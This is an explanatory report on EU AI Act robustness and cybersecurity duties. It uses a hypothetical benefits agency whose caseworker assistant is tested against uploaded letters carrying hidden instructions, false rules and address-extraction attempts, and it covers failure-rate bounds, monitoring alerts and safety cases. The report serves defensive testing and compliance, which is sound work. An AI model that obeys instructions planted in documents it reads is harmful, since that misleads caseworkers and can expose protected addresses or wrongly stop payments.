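Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the EU AI Act separates them. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that robustness in the Act concerns unintended causes and cybersecurity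 concerns deliberate ones. Adversarial robustness, as researchers call it, therefore belongs mainly under cybersecurity.

The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI put resistance to attack under technical robustness. Nolte and colleagues found that the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, was the first official document to move it to cybersecurity. The EU's separate Cybersecurity Act covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones, yet a certificate under that law can count as evidence of cybersecurity under the AI Act. A provider with a certificate may therefore be unsure which of its legal duties the certificate covers.

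A planted letter falls under cybersecurity, though it doesn't exactly fit the examples in paragraph 5. The paragraph describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, but the agency's letters are never used for training. The model receives them as input, so a letter with a hidden instruction or a false rule is closer to another example, inputs designed to make the model err. An attempt to extract an address is a confidentiality attack. The list is not exhaustive, so a provider can't leave planted documents out of its tests just because they aren't listed.

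The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply. An applicant may upload letters but has no authority to change what the assistant tells a caseworker, so paragraph 5 probably covers a hostile letter. It's less clear whether it also covers a caseworker who uses a valid account to probe another district's files.

Suppose a landlord's letter and an applicant's letter both wrongly give the limit on time abroad as twelve weeks, the landlord's by mistake and the applicant's to deceive. If the assistant repeats the figure, the caseworker gets the same wrong answer from either letter, but the error is a robustness problem in the first case and a cybersecurity problem in the second. Testers can't tell from a letter what its writer intended, so the agency could run such cases once and report the results under both headings. Conflicts between official circulars belong under robustness.

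Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after launch. The agency's model doesn't learn from its cases, so the rule may not apply. But if the assistant adds a false limit to a case file, the search could return that note a month later as though a caseworker had written it. The agency should test for this whether or not the rule applies.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most machine-learning research concerns models, so the regulatory documentation needs more than a model's benchmark score.

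### Standards that are mostly drafts

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity without defining it. Providers would normally look for the details in a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the European Commission requests, reviews and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a provider who follows one complies with the requirements it covers. Authorities then have to disprove compliance, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas.

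The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By the time of that update, one harmonised standard was available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering quality management, including governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life. Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable on 14 October 2026. The standard can help the agency show that it has an orderly testing procedure, but not that its assistant resists attack.

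The cybersecurity standard is more relevant to red-teaming but less far along. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft that went out for comment in May 2026, has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about what attackers know, red-teaming, acceptance criteria and test documentation. A provider that can't reasonably use a particular technique may substitute another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. According to the draft, no set of measures can eliminate every risk or guarantee protection against all attacks, so a provider that follows the final standard will have no grounds to claim that its assistant can't be broken.

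CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is another draft from May. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft on accuracy and robustness dated January 2027. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

The agency can already use ETSI EN 304 223, the European standard on AI security. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) reports that the standard lists indirect prompt injection as a risk and sets out 13 principles, from secure design to the end of a system's life. Following the standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission hasn't cited it for that purpose.

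The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, will give some suppliers another option for cybersecurity. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The supplier would still need evidence of accuracy and robustness, for instance on badly scanned letters.

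If no harmonised standard exists, Annex IV requires the provider to describe its own solutions. The agency will have to explain why it chose its threat model, thresholds and 12 templates.

### Who has to supply the evidence

The company that supplies the language model, the provider of the complete system, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) have separate duties. If the agency rents a model and builds the rest itself, it is both provider and deployer.

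| Party | Main duties | Evidence it is best placed to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Give system providers technical documentation; carry out adversarial testing if the model poses systemic risk under the Act | Results for the model alone, known weaknesses, notice of new releases |
| System provider | Manage risks, test the system, write the documentation and instructions, monitor performance, report serious incidents | Tests of a complete system version, with its corpus, filters and tools |
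| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch how it works in practice, keep logs | How caseworkers use the answers, and which errors affect decisions |

The European Union's amendments require a written agreement between the provider and the model supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The agency could use this agreement to obtain dated releases, notice of changes, and test results that include the number of attempts.

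A different rule applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An agency that bought a general office assistant on those terms and used it to assess claims would have all the duties of a provider, but much less right to the original provider's help.

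According to TechRound, deployers that are public authorities must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that has legal effects for them. Suppose a tenant asks why her payments stopped. To explain the assistant's part in the decision, the agency would need the answer the caseworker saw and the passages it was based on.

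### The United States

The nearest American equivalent to Annex IV is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the standards institute NIST issued in 2023. It recommends that organisations evaluate security and document how far their results apply beyond the conditions under which they developed the system. An agency could follow it with much the same test report it would write for the EU, but without the Act's deadlines or signature requirement.

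American companies can still face legal trouble over their safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before advertising them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The inquiry gives suppliers a reason to keep the evidence behind words like "robust", even though an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing.

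### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose the agency's draft documentation contains the sentence "The assistant is robust to prompt injection." That sentence doesn't specify a version, an attacker or a failure rate, so nobody could tell which test result would prove it wrong.

The agency has better material than that. After letter 22 misled the assistant, engineers labelled each passage with its source and restricted uploaded letters to questions about their own claim. Testers then uploaded the 300 hostile letters to the repaired version. Five outside testers also ran one campaign each, after practising on another product. From these results the agency could write:

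> Between 24 and 27 November 2026, we tested version 31 of the caseworker assistant (model release of 30 September; prompt 15; index snapshot of 23 November; ten passages per search; filter rules 8; source labels and letter restriction on; tools: draft letter, add note). We assumed an attacker who can upload five letters to one claim but can't see the corpus or the assistant's replies. We uploaded 300 typed letters, 25 variants of each of 12 templates, and asked an ordinary question about each letter's claim. The search returned the letter in 240 trials. We counted a failure if the answer contradicted official guidance, described incomplete papers as complete or revealed a fictitious address, or if the assistant used a tool without a request from the caseworker. Two people checked every answer and tool log and found no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0% if the trials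 were independent, and 2.0% at an assumed correlation of 0.1 within templates. Five outside testers, with five letters each, also caused no failures, which puts the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds at 45%. We did not test photographed letters, text pasted into the question box, attackers who can see replies, or stolen accounts. These results no longer apply if we change the model, prompt, filters, permissions, search settings or tools, and they expire on 31 December 2026 regardless, because new documents change what the search returns.

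This is much less impressive than the original sentence, but the tests support it. The bounds of 2.0% and 45% differ because the first applies to a single letter like the 300 in the test, and the second to a person who has five letters and can choose what to write. Lowering the second bound to 5% would take 59 campaigns without a success, which the agency probably can't afford. It could learn more from its five campaigns by first checking whether the same testers can find the known fault in the old version.

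The search retrieved the letter in 240 trials. In the other 60, the model never saw the letter, so those trials tested only the search. If the agency changes the search so that it returns every letter, the relevant bound is the one from the 240 trials, which is 1.2% if those trials were independent.

Caseworkers need a shorter version in their instructions. It could state that no test letter misled the assistant, that up to about one similar letter in 50 might, and that caseworkers should open the official circular before they stop anyone's payments.

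### From a test result to a safety case

The rewritten claim describes how one version performed in one set of tests. It doesn't show that the agency can safely use the assistant. To show that, the agency can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment.

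The agency's main claim might be that uploaded letters are very unlikely to expose a protected address or wrongly stop someone's payments. The argument for this claim could have five parts.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A letter can't affect answers about other people's claims | Inspection of the search restriction; nightly tests from several accounts | A fault in how the software links letters to claims |
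| The assistant has no access to protected addresses | Inspection of the index, which leaves those files out | Somebody copies an address into an ordinary case note |
| The assistant can't send data outside the agency | Blocked outside connections; tests of browser traffic | A new tool that emails applicants |
| A letter seldom puts a false rule into an answer about its own claim | The 300 letters and the five campaigns | A new model, or more skilful attackers |
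| The agency notices many of the false rules that get through | An alert for rules that cite only an uploaded letter, tested with planted failures | An answer that cites a circular as well as the letter |

The first three parts depend on permissions and other limits outside the model. The fourth is the robustness claim, and the fifth covers some of the failures that the fourth allows.

Suppose the alert catches 14 of 20 planted failures, and outsiders upload 5,000 hostile letters similar to those in the test. At the 2.0% bound, 100 of those letters would lead to false answers. The alert's catch rate in the test is 70%, but with only 20 planted failures, its true catch rate could be as low as 49%, which would leave 51 of the 100 false answers unnoticed. With 95% confidence in each bound, the agency can have at least 90% confidence in both together.

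That calculation assumes the alert works as well on real failures as on planted ones. A letter that looks official enough to fool the model may also avoid the alert more often. The reverse happened in the LLMail-Inject contest, but the agency can't count on that. It should test the alert on wrong answers that hostile letters produced in earlier versions.

The agency must then decide whether 51 unnoticed errors would be acceptable. If each error could stop someone's rent money, the agency might require a caseworker to confirm the rule in the official circular before stopping any payment. The safety case would then need evidence that caseworkers do this even when they are busy.

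A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The agency could ask someone outside the project to read its draft and find its weakest part.

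### Tests or built-in limits

People can reasonably disagree about how much of this argument should depend on tests. The Act gives some support for relying on them, because it requires thresholds expressed as probabilities and an appropriate level of protection, not a perfect one. Regulators also approve medicines based on trial results, without proof that no patient will be harmed.

Tests also have the practical advantage of examining the system that engineers built, which may differ from the one they designed. A permission filter can look correct in the design while the index still holds last week's permissions. Someone who inspected each part of Microsoft 365 Copilot separately could have missed EchoLeak, which arose from the combination of those parts.

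The case for built-in limits is that attackers respond to defences, whereas a disease doesn't change its symptoms in response to a drug trial. An applicant whose letter fails can write another. Nasr and colleagues revised their attacks in this way and broke most of the defences they tested. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, the agency also has to limit the damage a successful attack can do. No practical number of trials would provide enough evidence about very rare failures.

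Limits have drawbacks, however. If the agency keeps protected addresses out of the index, caseworkers have to look them up elsewhere. Limits also can't prevent every failure. A permission filter doesn't check whether statements are true, so an assistant that is allowed to read an applicant's letter can repeat anything in it, including false statements.

The balance between limits and tests should therefore depend on the failure. For a leaked address or an unauthorised change to a case file, the documentation should rest mainly on limits, with tests to check that they work, because a low attack success rate is weak support for a claim about harm the agency can't undo. For a false rule in an answer about the applicant's own claim, only stopping the assistant from reading letters would fully prevent the failure, and that would remove much of the assistant's value. The documentation therefore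 has to rely more on bounded test results and monitoring, and the agency has to state how many errors it will accept.

If a supplier's only evidence that its assistant won't misuse a tool is a success rate, the agency should ask what would prevent harm if an attack succeeded. If nothing would, the agency should leave the tool disconnected.
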